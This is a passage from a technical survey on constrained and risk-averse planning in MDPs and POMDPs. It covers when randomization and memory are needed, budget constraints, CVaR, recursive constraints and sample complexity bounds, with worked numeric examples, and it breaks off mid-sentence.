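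- **The running total.** The variance must now be zero. The planner can stop with 0, or accept a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and then add either 0 or 1. A planner who sees the total adds 1 after a 0 and nothing after a 1, so every run ends at 1. Without the total the planner has to stop with 0, even if it may toss coins.
- **Further history.** Chance sends the process through one of two states that have no effect on later rewards, and the planner then faces the decision from the first example. A deterministic planner who remembers which state came up can take the second action only after one of them. If that state has probability 1/4, the mean is 0.25 and the variance 0.44. A deterministic planner who knows only the time, the state and the total earns nothing.

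In the last example, the policy uses the history only as a source of randomness. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that, in general, a planner that can randomize and see the running total gains nothing from further history. The mean and variance depend only on the distribution of the final total, and a policy that randomizes based on time, state and running total can reproduce any distribution that a history-dependent policy achieves.

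If the objective penalizes variance instead of limiting it, mixing policies brings no gain, so randomization is unnecessary. When rewards are nonnegative and accumulate until a goal is reached, finite memory is also enough, because the planner has to track the running total only up to the saturation point of Piribauer and colleagues, which is computable in polynomial time.

### One toss at the start or a toss at every step

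An example from Křetínský and Meggendorfer shows that when a policy randomizes can matter. The planner can stay in the start state, where the reward is 5 per step, or leave permanently. Leaving gives a reward of 10 per step with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The long-run average reward must have a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR at level 0.05 of at least 2.

Always staying has a mean of only 5, and always leaving has a CVaR of 0. If the planner tosses a coin once and leaves with probability 1/4, the mean is 6 and the CVaR is 2.5. The planner must remember the result, which takes one bit. A stationary policy that leaves with any fixed positive probability at each step fails, because the planner eventually leaves in almost every run and the CVaR falls to 0.

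Without the constraint on the mean, the planner would need neither randomization nor memory. A mixture of policies never has a higher CVaR than the best policy in it, so for single rewards and long-run averages, some deterministic stationary policy maximizes CVaR.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, compare the two kinds of randomization for limits on probabilities. In constrained reachability, the planner maximizes the probability of reaching one set of states and must reach another with at least a given probability. Once the process enters either set, it can't leave. They prove that if the problem is feasible, the planner can achieve the optimum by choosing once, at random, between two deterministic stationary policies. They assign a reward of 1 to every step in a target set, so that the long-run average reward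 equals the probability of reaching the set, and then apply a known result about long-run averages.

A stationary policy that tosses at every step also suffices for constrained reachability, but two related problems behave differently:

- **Reaching one set while avoiding another.** Suppose the planner can wait forever or leave, and leaving leads to a goal or a trap with equal probability. If at least 90% of runs must avoid the trap, exactly 20% should leave. Under a stationary policy either all runs leave or none do. A single toss between waiting and leaving solves the problem.
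- **Visiting two sets infinitely often.** Suppose the planner can repeatedly go left to one set or right to the other. A deterministic stationary policy always goes the same way, so no mixture of such policies visits both sets infinitely often in every run. The planner can alternate, using one extra bit, or toss a fair coin at every visit. Wagner and colleagues show that one bit added to the state always makes a mixture of two deterministic stationary policies sufficient.

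For expected discounted payoffs the two kinds of randomization are interchangeable, because they can produce the same occupancy measure. For the distribution of a total reward, the planner must also see the running total. Let $x_1(s,w,a)$ and $x_2(s,w,a)$ be the expected numbers of times that two policies take action $a$ in state $s$ with running total $w$. Piribauer and colleagues show that a planner can replace an initial toss, which selects the first policy with probability $p$, by choosing actions with probabilities

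$$\pi(a \mid s,w) = \frac{p\,x_1(s,w,a) + (1-p)\,x_2(s,w,a)}{\sum_b \big(p\,x_1(s,w,b) + (1-p)\,x_2(s,w,b)\big)}.$$

The final total then has the same distribution as under the mixture.

The earlier one-state example, with a safe action and a risky one, shows how this works. A toss at the start chose "always risky" with probability 0.4 and "always safe" otherwise. A planner who sees the cost so far can imitate this by taking the risky action with probability 0.4 at the first step. After that, it uses the running cost in place of a memory of the toss, taking the risky action if the cost is positive and the safe one if it is zero.

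The formula requires the expected numbers of visits to be finite. A policy that waits forever violates this condition, so the problem with the trap needs a different remedy. With a clock, the planner can toss a coin at the first step only and wait at every later step.

### A clock in place of the coin

In the one-state example, the planner can earn a reward of 1 at no cost or 3 at a cost of 1 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a discounted budget of 4. Choosing the costly action with probability 0.4 at every step earns a discounted total of 18 on average. A planner that keeps track of the time step can also earn 18 without randomizing.

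A risky action at time $t$ costs $0.9^t$, and the planner takes the risk whenever the remaining budget allows it. The first four steps cost $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439$, which leaves 0.561 of the budget of 4. Risky actions at times 4 and 5 would cost 0.656 and 0.590, so the planner takes the safe action. At time 6 the cost is 0.531, so it takes the risk. It next takes the risk at times 34 and 61, and so on forever. The total cost is exactly 4, so the reward is $10 + 2 \cdot 4 = 18$. A planner that never takes the risk after time 6 still gets 17.94.

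The greedy rule works because the planner can always use the rest of the budget later. Let $b_t$ be the budget left at time $t$. Taking the risk at every remaining step would use $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, so the planner can use the whole budget only if $b_t \le \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Taking the risk at time $t$ subtracts $\gamma^t$ from both sides, which gives the same inequality for time $t+1$. The planner plays safe only if $b_t < \gamma^t$. The budget then stays the same, and it still satisfies the inequality for time $t+1$ if $\gamma^t \le \gamma^{t+1}/(1-\gamma)$, which means $\gamma \ge 1/2$.

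With a smaller discount factor, the clock may not be enough to replace randomization. For $\gamma = 0.4$ and a budget of 0.8, taking the risk at time 0 exceeds the budget, and taking it at every later step uses only 0.67. The best timetable earns 3, while a randomized policy uses the whole budget and earns 3.27. Randour and colleagues knew of no algorithm that decides, for every rational discount factor and target, whether some timetable hits the target exactly. A clock doesn't help if each run has only one decision. In the knapsack MDP, for example, the best deterministic policy earns 3.67 and the best randomized one 4.44, with or without a clock.

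Randomization can also replace the memory a policy uses to count steps. Křetínský and Meggendorfer modify their example so that an attempt to leave succeeds only with probability $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$ per step. For a quarter of the runs to leave, a deterministic policy has to keep trying for a fixed number of steps and count them. For $n = 20$, this takes about 300,000 steps and as many memory states. A randomized policy needs only one bit, which records whether it is still trying. After each failed attempt, it gives up with probability about $3\varepsilon$. Giving up is then three times as likely as leaving, so a quarter of the runs leave.

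### When several requirements need more memory

With several percentile constraints, the planner may need randomization and a large memory. Randomization is necessary in the earlier example from Randour and colleagues, in which each of two options meets one of two targets and must be chosen with probability 1/2. They prove the need for memory with a process that first moves left or right at random $k$ times, after which the planner makes $k$ such choices. For each $i$, the $i$th random move and the $i$th choice must include one left and one right. The planner therefore has to choose the opposite of each random move, which requires remembering the entire sequence.

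This takes $2^k$ memory states for $2k$ requirements, but a computer stores the sequence in only $k$ bits. A table that lists an action for every memory state would have over a million entries for $k = 20$.

Meeting targets for the long-run averages of several weights can require unlimited memory. Suppose each step spent in a left state adds 1 to the first weight, each step spent in a right state adds 1 to the second, and moving between the states adds nothing. To get a long-run average of 1/2 on both weights, the planner can stay for one step on each side, then two, then three, and so on, so that the share of time spent moving tends to zero. A policy with finite memory either settles on one side or keeps moving at some positive rate, so it misses at least one target. If both averages may fall slightly short, finite memory suffices again.

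### The price of forgetting

Taking away memory can lower the value of the best policy and also make that policy harder to find. For example, variance problems are strongly NP-hard for planners who can't see their running total. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives another example, in which the planner knows that one of two transition models is correct, but not which, and wants to minimize the expected cost under the worse one. Evaluating a fixed policy takes only two ordinary calculations, but finding the best Markov policy is NP-hard.

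The reduction is again from the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Each number has its own stage with two actions. In the first model, one action has a cost equal to that number and the other has zero cost. The second model swaps these costs. A deterministic Markov policy therefore incurs the sum of one group under one model and the sum of the other group under the other. For the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4, the best split is 7 and 7, so the worst-case cost is 7.

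A planner that remembers the first stage does much better. If it incurs a cost of 3 there, it knows which model is correct and can avoid every later cost, so its worst-case cost is 3. The problem in this example is NP-hard only because the planner is forbidden to use what it has seen.

Finding the best randomized Markov policy is also NP-hard. In the simple construction, a fair coin at every stage gives half the total under both models, whatever the numbers are, so Li adds a second decision to each stage that makes any randomization between the two main actions raise the sum of the two expected costs. Li also gives an instance where the optimal worst-case cost is −1, but a deterministic policy with a worst-case cost of 0 gets worse under any slight change to its action probabilities. Methods that improve a policy in small steps can get stuck at that policy.

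Li restricts the planner to Markov policies because a history-dependent policy can take exponential space to write down. Although this is a good reason not to store a complete table, it is only weak grounds for discarding a single observation that identifies the model.

### Whether to deploy a randomized policy

Randomized policies can earn more reward, need less memory, and be found with a linear program instead of an NP-hard search. With one expected-cost constraint, an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most one state, so its behaviour need not be erratic.

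Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that a source of randomness is not always available. Most software can use a pseudorandom number generator instead, but rules against random choices, or ethical objections to them, are harder to get around. A deterministic policy can sometimes replace random numbers with irrelevant past events, as in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's third example, but a regulator who objects to leaving a decision to chance is unlikely to accept this.

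A more practical concern is what happens in individual runs. In the one-state example, three policies have the same expected reward of 18 and the same expected cost of 4:

| Policy | Cost of a run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One toss at the start | 10 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 4.9 |
| A toss at every step | varies around 4 | 1.1 |
| Timetable | exactly 4 | 0 |

An operator who randomizes once at the start and draws the risky policy knows from the first step that the run's cost will be two and a half times the limit. The timetable never exceeds the limit. It is also easier to audit, because an auditor can tell from a single run whether the controller followed it, whereas estimating a probability of 0.4 from 100 observed choices gives a standard error of about five percentage points.

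A timetable like this one is therefore better when the same decision recurs often and the discount factor is close to 1. The case for randomizing is much stronger when each run has only one important decision, because a deterministic planner then has no later step at which to use the rest of the budget. If individual overruns matter in that case, the planner should limit them explicitly, since a limit on the average cost does not.

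## Constraints and risk under partial observability

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner has to infer the state from noisy observations. Many budget problems have this form. *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) mentions aircraft maintenance, where inspections reveal damage only imperfectly but failures must be extremely rare. Another example is a radio device that borrows a channel without knowing for certain whether the channel's owner is transmitting.

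Planning in POMDPs is already PSPACE-hard without a limit on expected cost. Adding one does not raise the worst-case complexity class, but optimal policies may then have to randomize, and they may exceed the limit after some observations.

### Beliefs

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a rover can cross a cave through tunnel A, which is rocky with probability 0.5, or through tunnel B, which is certainly clear. A sensor reports whether tunnel A is rocky and is right 80% of the time. The probability that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.8 after a report of rocks and falls to 0.2 after a report that it is clear.

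The probability distribution over states, given all past actions and observations, is called the belief. If the planner takes action $a$ with belief $b$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

$$b'(s') \propto \Pr(o \mid s',a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

The belief summarizes everything in the history that matters for later rewards. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and without constraints it has an optimal deterministic policy. This MDP is difficult to solve because the number of reachable beliefs can grow exponentially with the horizon.

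Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model. The complexity for horizons written in binary appears to be unknown, according to *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can solve the exact infinite-horizon problem in general, even with discounting.

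### What a budget adds

A constrained POMDP (CPOMDP) is a POMDP with one or more limits on expected total cost. A linear program can handle such limits in polynomial time when the state is fully observable. Even with hidden states, the planner needs only a little randomization.

Suppose there are $K$ constraints and a finite horizon. A policy's expected reward and its $K$ expected costs form a point in $K+1$ dimensions. Every randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its point is a weighted average of theirs. By Carathéodory's theorem, this average needs at most $K+2$ deterministic policies, or $K+1$ if the point is on the boundary. The best policy's point is on the boundary, because no policy with the same costs earns more. The planner can therefore randomly choose one of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies at the start and follow it throughout.

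Brice and colleagues use the same idea for a planner who does not know which of $n$ possible environments it faces and wants to maximize expected reward in the worst of them. They prove that a mixture of $n$ deterministic policies is enough and that the problem is PSPACE-complete. A complete policy would not fit into polynomial memory because the number of observation sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 5 observations and 10 steps, there are nearly ten million. Their algorithm instead guesses each policy one action at a time, working through the possible observations in turn and keeping only the $n$ expected payoffs of each branch.

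This also settles the complexity of finite-horizon CPOMDPs, where the question is whether some policy has an expected reward of at least $v$ and keeps within every budget. This is equivalent to requiring $K+1$ objectives, the reward minus $v$ and each budget minus its cost, to be at least zero in expectation. A POMDP with several objectives is equivalent to one with several environments, so this problem is in PSPACE too. Requiring a deterministic policy does not change the complexity class, because the algorithm can guess one policy instead of $K+1$. In fully observed MDPs, by contrast, the same requirement turns a polynomial-time problem into an NP-hard one.

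Membership in PSPACE does not make large instances practical. Brice and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that may use exponential memory. It computes the achievable payoff vectors for longer and longer horizons and discards those that another vector matches or beats in every environment. It solved a problem with 574 states and a horizon of five steps in 13 minutes, but the longest horizon it solved for on any instance was seven steps.

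### Pairs of value vectors

Exact POMDP solvers store each conditional plan as a vector that lists its expected reward from every state. The plan's value at a belief is the average of these entries, weighted by the belief. At each update the solver builds longer plans from the existing ones and discards those that are not best at any belief.

Isom and colleagues give each plan a second vector for its expected cost. A plan is worth keeping if, at some belief, it meets the budget and beats every other plan that also meets it. The test needs a binary variable for each of the other plans to track whether that plan meets the budget, so it is a mixed-integer program instead of a linear one.

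In one example, a monitor must report a change quickly but may raise a false alarm with probability at most 0.2. The change happens with probability 0.01 at each step. After four updates, the resulting policy raises the alarm once the probability that the change has happened exceeds 0.40, with an expected delay of about four steps. A known conservative rule waits until this probability exceeds 0.80.

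The method considers only deterministic policies. Isom and colleagues justified this with a theorem about MDPs with continuous state spaces. *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) showed that the theorem does not apply. The theorem requires the next state to have a continuous distribution, but a planner with a given belief can reach only one next belief per observation.

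In their counterexample, a trader owns an item that spoils with probability 0.1 per step, and the trader cannot see whether it has spoiled. Selling costs 1, earns 1 if the item is still fresh, and ends the process. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected discounted cost may be at most 0.95. Selling immediately would exceed this limit, so the best deterministic policy sells after one step, for an expected discounted reward of $0.9 \cdot 0.9 = 0.81$. A randomized policy can sell immediately with probability 0.95 and otherwise never sell, for an expected reward of 0.95.

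The exact method is also flawed because at every update it discards all plans that exceed the full budget, even though an optimal policy may use such a plan after an unlikely observation.

Kim and colleagues correct both flaws in an exact method, but its pruning step is so slow that it completed only five updates on the monitoring problem. They therefore also give an approximate method, which plans only for a sample of pairs $(b,d)$ of a belief and a remaining budget. For each pair, a small linear program finds the best mixture of at most $K+1$ plans. After action $a$, the remaining budget becomes

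$$d' = \frac{d - C(b,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $C(b,a)$ is the expected cost of the action. The planner gets the same $d'$ whatever it observes next. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the budget should ideally be divided unevenly among the observations, but the number of combinations would explode. McMahan's schemes for fully observed MDPs solve this distribution problem with a second dynamic program.

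The method computed policies for a ticket-booking dialogue with 1,945 states from only 50 sampled pairs. The dialogue system asked more questions when the limit on wrongly issued tickets was stricter. However, the policies can exceed the cost limit, because the method estimates costs from the sampled beliefs alone.

### Linear programs over beliefs

If the planner can reach only finitely many beliefs, the occupancy linear program works with beliefs in place of states. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) extended this to larger problems by choosing a finite set of beliefs and replacing any other belief with a weighted average of beliefs in the set. For example, if the set contains only "certainly rocky" and "certainly clear", the rover's belief of 0.8 becomes "certainly rocky" with probability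 0.8 and "certainly clear" with probability 0.2.

This replacement in effect gives the planner free information about the state, so the program's value is never below the true optimum. The resulting policy moves among the chosen beliefs at random, and a system of linear equations gives its exact reward and cost. If the true cost exceeds the budget, Poupart and colleagues lower the budget used in the program until the true cost is within the original budget.

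They compared their method with Kim and colleagues' on nine problems, with about 1,000 seconds for each. The older method found no policy within the budget on five of them. On the booking dialogue, the linear program's policy got a reward of −2.51, which equalled the upper bound, so it was optimal. The older method got −2.81. On a maze problem, the linear program's policy got 0 and the upper bound was 2.49, so a much better policy may exist.

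Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, used similar programs to measure how requiring deterministic policies affects reward and running time. In most of their finite-horizon problems, this requirement barely lowered the reward but made the computation much slower. Over infinite horizons, it tended to lower the reward but had a negligible effect on running time.

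### Column generation

Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, improve a method that Yost and Washburn published in 2000. It uses the fact that an optimal mixture contains very few policies. Let $V_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ be the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$, and $x_\pi$ the probability of drawing it. The best mixture of the policies found so far solves

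$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_\pi V_\pi x_\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\pi C_\pi x_\pi \le B, \qquad \sum_\pi x_\pi = 1.$$

The algorithm alternates between this small linear program and an ordinary POMDP solver:

1. Start with a policy that has the lowest expected cost.
2. Solve the linear program. Besides a mixture, this gives a price $\lambda$, the rate at which the value would rise with the budget.
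3. Solve the unconstrained POMDP with reward $R - \lambda C$, and add the resulting policy to the linear program.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\lambda$ stops changing.

Each round also gives an upper bound on the optimum, $\lambda B + \max_\pi (V_\pi - \lambda C_\pi)$.

The trader's first policy is never to sell. It leaves the budget unused, so $\lambda = 0$, and the POMDP solver returns the policy that sells immediately, with reward 1 and cost 1. The linear program then gives this policy probability 0.95, which yields a value of 0.95 and sets $\lambda = 1$. Selling after $t$ steps is now worth $0.81^t - 0.9^t$, which is never positive. The upper bound is therefore also 0.95, so the mixture is optimal.

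As with full observability, the right Lagrange multiplier alone does not determine the mixture of policies, so the linear program is still needed. If several independent agents share one budget, the solver plans for each agent separately, and at most one agent needs to randomize.

The algorithm always finds an optimal policy over a finite horizon if it uses exact solvers, but every round then requires solving a PSPACE-hard problem. Walraven and Spaan therefore use an approximate solver and convert its result into a graph of actions and observations, whose reward and cost they can compute exactly. They compared this method with a finite-horizon version of Poupart and colleagues' linear program on 10-step robot mazes in which the robot is limited to four moves on average. The gap is the difference between the reward and the method's own upper bound.

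| Maze | Column generation: reward | Gap | Linear program over beliefs: reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniHall | 773.8 | 0 | 773.8 | 0 |
| 4x3 | 815.6 | 0.1 | 811.2 | 4.5 |
| Maze20 | 182.5 | 14.5 | 62.0 | 199.3 |
| Hallway | 240.2 | 102.3 | 88.7 | 313.8 |

In a maintenance problem with six bridges and 24 steps, column generation came within 0.2% of its upper bound in about 24 minutes. The budget was 572, a fifth of what an unconstrained planner would spend. The standard deviation of the cost was 82, which means many runs must have exceeded the budget.

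### Tree search and short horizons

All these methods compute a policy in advance from a complete model. Monte Carlo tree search plans during execution, simulating many possible futures from the current belief and trying promising actions more often. In 2018, Lee and colleagues adapted it to CPOMDPs by adjusting the weight on cost during the search. Their method needs only a simulator and can handle larger problems than the methods above, but its guarantee is weak. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as convergence in the limit under additional assumptions. Ho and colleagues point out that stopping the search early may return a policy that breaks the constraint.

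Stronger guarantees are possible if the horizon is a fixed constant, because the number of histories is then polynomial in the size of the model. The planner can treat histories as states and find an optimal randomized policy with the occupancy linear program. With 10 actions and 5 observations, there are about 6 million four-step histories, but about $10^{17}$ ten-step histories.

Finding the best deterministic policy remains NP-hard even then, because the knapsack reduction needs only one decision per run. In 2019, Khonji, Jasour and Williams gave an approximation scheme for this case that runs in polynomial time for any fixed horizon, comes close to the optimum and approximately meets the constraints. The histories form a tree because each has a single predecessor, and trees are also the easy case for Khonji's scheme for fully observed MDPs.

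### Policies that plan to overspend

Suppose the rover incurs a cost of 10 if it drives over rocks, and its expected cost may be at most 5. Driving through tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports a clear tunnel. The two reports are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which meets the limit. An optimal CPOMDP policy can therefore send the rover into a tunnel that is probably rocky, even though tunnel B is still available. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

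As in the knapsack MDP, Bellman's principle fails because the right action after a report of rocks depends on how much of the limit the policy uses after the opposite report. A planner that replans after the report with a limit of 5 would choose tunnel B. In a simplified version of the example, a rover earns 12 by always taking tunnel A, 10 by committing to tunnel B at the start, and only about 6 by heading for tunnel A and then replanning.

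Ho and colleagues' remedy, the recursively constrained POMDP, applies the limit after every history $h_t$. If $W(h_t)$ is the expected discounted cost so far and $V_C(h_t)$ the expected discounted cost from then on, the policy must satisfy

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_C(h_t) \le B \quad\text{for every history } h_t \text{ that it can reach.}$$

After a report of rocks, taking tunnel A would bring the constraint's left-hand side to 8, violating the constraint. Bellman's principle holds again once the state includes the remaining budget, updated as in Kim and colleagues' method. Randomization is also no longer necessary, for the same reason as with strict budgets.

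Ho and colleagues' algorithm searches a tree of beliefs and remaining budgets. If it stops, its policy satisfies all the constraints and is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum, but on some problems it may never stop. The table compares it with Walraven and Spaan's method, with and without replanning at every step. Each entry gives the average reward and the share of runs that violated the recursive constraint.

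| Problem | Planned once | Replanned | Recursive constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.0, 51% | 6.1, 0% | 10.0, 0% |
| Avoiding a tiger behind one of two doors | −1.7, 75% | −3.0, 14% | −5.8, 0% |
| Rock sampling with 7 rocks | 12.0, 41% | 9.6, 18% | 11.8, 0% |
| Rock sampling with 8 rocks | 10.8, 36% | 11.2, 20% | 6.6, 0% |
| Three tunnels | 1.6, 50% | 1.2, 31% | 1.0, 0% |

Slow computation may account for part of the lost reward. Even when the budgets were too large to have any effect, the new algorithm earned much less reward than an ordinary POMDP solver on rock sampling with 7 rocks.

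Whether exceeding the budget on some branches is a flaw depends on the budget's purpose. If a company runs a large fleet of rovers and cares about its total repair bill, the ordinary CPOMDP policy is right, and the recursive constraint needlessly reduces reward. If the limit is supposed to protect each rover, then limiting the average cost, as computed at the start, is the wrong requirement.

The recursive constraint can also reward a planner for observing less. If the rover could switch off its sensor, its expected cost in tunnel A would stay at 5, and the constraint would let it take that tunnel and earn 12 instead of 10, even though the rocks would do just as much damage. A designer who uses this constraint should therefore not let the planner choose how much it observes.

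### Learning with a window of recent observations

If the model is unknown, the planner can't compute beliefs. Zaccaria and colleagues instead treat the last $\ell+1$ observations and the $\ell$ actions between them as the state of an ordinary constrained MDP. This works if old observations soon stop mattering. They assume that if two histories lead to different beliefs, each further step with the same action and observation shrinks the difference by at least a factor of $1-\kappa$. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the window then changes expected totals by at most

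$$\delta(\ell) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A planner that lowers the budget by $\delta(\ell)$ can be sure that any policy within the lower budget also meets the original one.

The learning algorithm adjusts the policy and the weight $\lambda$ on cost together. After $N$ rounds, the average shortfall in reward and the average overrun of the cost limit are both at most proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, plus terms for the window and estimation errors. According to Zaccaria and colleagues, these are the first guarantees for CPOMDPs that cover reward and cost together after a finite number of rounds.

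The guarantee covers the average over all rounds, so any single policy, including the last one, may far exceed the budget. An operator can still use the guarantee by drawing one of the $N$ policies at random and keeping that policy, but this also meets the budget only on average.

Long windows also require a lot of computation. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of at most 0.1 requires $\ell = 11$. In the test problem, a 7 × 7 grid with 5 observations and 4 actions, there are about $10^{15}$ windows of that length. The experiments used shorter windows and, as expected, both errors levelled off closer to zero as the window grew.

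### Chance constraints and CVaR with hidden states

A CPOMDP can express a limit on the probability of entering a bad state in the same way as an MDP, by assigning a cost of 1 to the first visit. Poupart and colleagues prefer such limits to strict budgets, because a robot can rarely rule out a crash, and a strict budget would then leave no feasible policy.

The planner doesn't have to observe the event it is trying to avoid. If the total cost is limited, the hidden state can include the running total. Static CVaR works similarly, with one ordinary POMDP per threshold. If rewards and costs are small whole numbers, these larger models have polynomial size, so finite-horizon planning stays in PSPACE.

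Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, instead use nested CVaR, which they call iterated CVaR. Their basic planner estimates it by sampling $N$ next beliefs for every action at every step of the horizon. They prove that the estimate converges, as $N$ grows, to the correct value of a model that represents each belief by a fixed number of sample states.

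Computation grows exponentially with the horizon. With 100 sample states per belief, 20 next beliefs and 5 actions, each further step multiplies the work by 10,000. Strong risk aversion also makes the error bounds much weaker. For a horizon of three steps, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.05 requires about 100,000 times as many sampled beliefs to keep the same guarantee against underestimating the cost. Pariente and Indelman also adapt two tree-search methods that search unpromising actions less. On benchmark problems, their planners had lower tail risk than the risk-neutral versions.

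Their nested CVaR objective has a weakness specific to hidden states. It applies CVaR to the next belief but uses the expected cost within each belief, so the planner is risk-neutral about anything it never observes. Suppose the rover always takes tunnel A, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. In the worst half of cases the tunnel is rocky, so the static CVaR of the cost is 10. Nested CVaR gives 8 with the noisy sensor, because the expected cost after the worse of the two reports is 8. With no sensor it gives only 5. Nested CVaR tends to be too pessimistic in fully observed problems, but here it gives a lower risk when the rover has less information.

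## How many samples learning needs under constraints and risk aversion

Most of the methods so far assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities, but a learner has to estimate them from data. Theorists often give the learner a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The sample complexity is the number of simulator calls the learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. It doesn't include computation time, and computing the policy can still be NP-hard.

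Suppose the learner observes the state fully, and rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. Without constraints, the sample complexity of a discounted MDP is

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms, with matching upper and lower bounds. With 10 states, 3 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 3 million samples. The tolerance is then 1% of the largest possible total, which is 10.

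### Small overruns or none

A limit $B$ on expected cost does not increase this number if the final policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, call this relaxed feasibility. Under strict feasibility, the final policy's expected cost may not exceed $B$ at all, although single runs still may. They prove that the sample complexity then rises to

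$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \zeta = B - \min_\pi \mathbb{E}[C],$$

with a matching lower bound for discount factors close to 1. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the slack of the safest policy, meaning how far its expected cost is below the limit.

The extra factor arises because the learner guarantees strict feasibility by using a smaller error tolerance. It lowers the budget by some $\varepsilon'$ and then allows an overrun of $\varepsilon'$. A mixture that follows the safest policy with probability $\varepsilon'/\zeta$, and otherwise the best policy for the original budget, meets the lower budget and loses at most $\varepsilon'/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ in reward. Lowering the budget therefore sacrifices no more than that. Setting $\varepsilon' = \zeta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ keeps the loss to at most $\varepsilon$, and substituting this $\varepsilon'$ for $\varepsilon$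 in the relaxed bound gives the strict one.

Vaswani and colleagues use a choice between two options to explain why no learner can avoid this factor. The first option has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of $B + \zeta$. The second has no reward and an expected cost of $B - \zeta$. The best policy chooses each half the time and earns 5. A learner that overestimates the second option's cost by 0.1 must choose that option more often to be sure of meeting the limit $B$. This lowers its reward by 0.05 when $\zeta = 5$, by 0.56 when $\zeta = 0.5$, and by all 5 when $\zeta = 0.1$. Underestimating the cost would instead make the policy exceed the limit.

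For the MDP with 10 states and 3 actions, the strict bound gives these numbers:

| Slack $\zeta$ | Samples relative to relaxed feasibility | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 million |
| 4 | 6.25 | 19 million |
| 1 | 100 | 300 million |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 30 billion |

The ratios are more informative than the totals because these figures omit the large constants in the proofs. The learner doesn't have to know $\zeta$ in advance. With $\zeta = 0.1$, estimating it to within a factor of 2 takes about 3 million further samples, a tiny fraction of the total. Adding a safer fallback action, such as stopping the vehicle, increases the slack and so reduces the number of samples needed.

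### Large state spaces and long-run averages

These bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use when there are millions of them. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume instead that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. The learner then needs to sample only about $d$ well-chosen state-action pairs. Their algorithm needs

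$$\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ samples (relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\zeta^2\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ samples (strict)},$$

again up to constants and logarithms. With a million states, 3 actions and 20 features, the relaxed bound is 400 million, compared with 300 billion for a learner that treats every state separately. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ is the best possible, but they have no lower bound for the strict case.

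For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) proves upper bounds for both cases and a matching lower bound for strict feasibility. These bounds replace $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ with the sum of two quantities, which measure how much the starting state can affect the total reward and how long the process can take to settle into the states it keeps revisiting. Strict feasibility multiplies the bound by $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is now the slack per step. In all three settings, this factor is one over the square of the slack per step, which is $\zeta(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted setting.

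### Why tail objectives need more data

At $\alpha = 0.01$, about one run in 100 falls in the tail that determines CVaR, so 10,000 runs yield about 100 relevant outcomes. Suppose a learner estimates the CVaR of a fixed policy from $n$ complete runs, with totals between 0 and $D$. If the threshold is the VaR, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fall below it, so the average shortfall over all $n$ runs has a standard error of at most $D\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. The CVaR formula divides this average by $\alpha$, which raises the bound to $D/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. Estimating CVaR as accurately as a mean can therefore take about $1/\alpha$ times as many runs.

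Finding a good policy is harder than evaluating one. For nested CVaR with discounted rewards, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove the bounds

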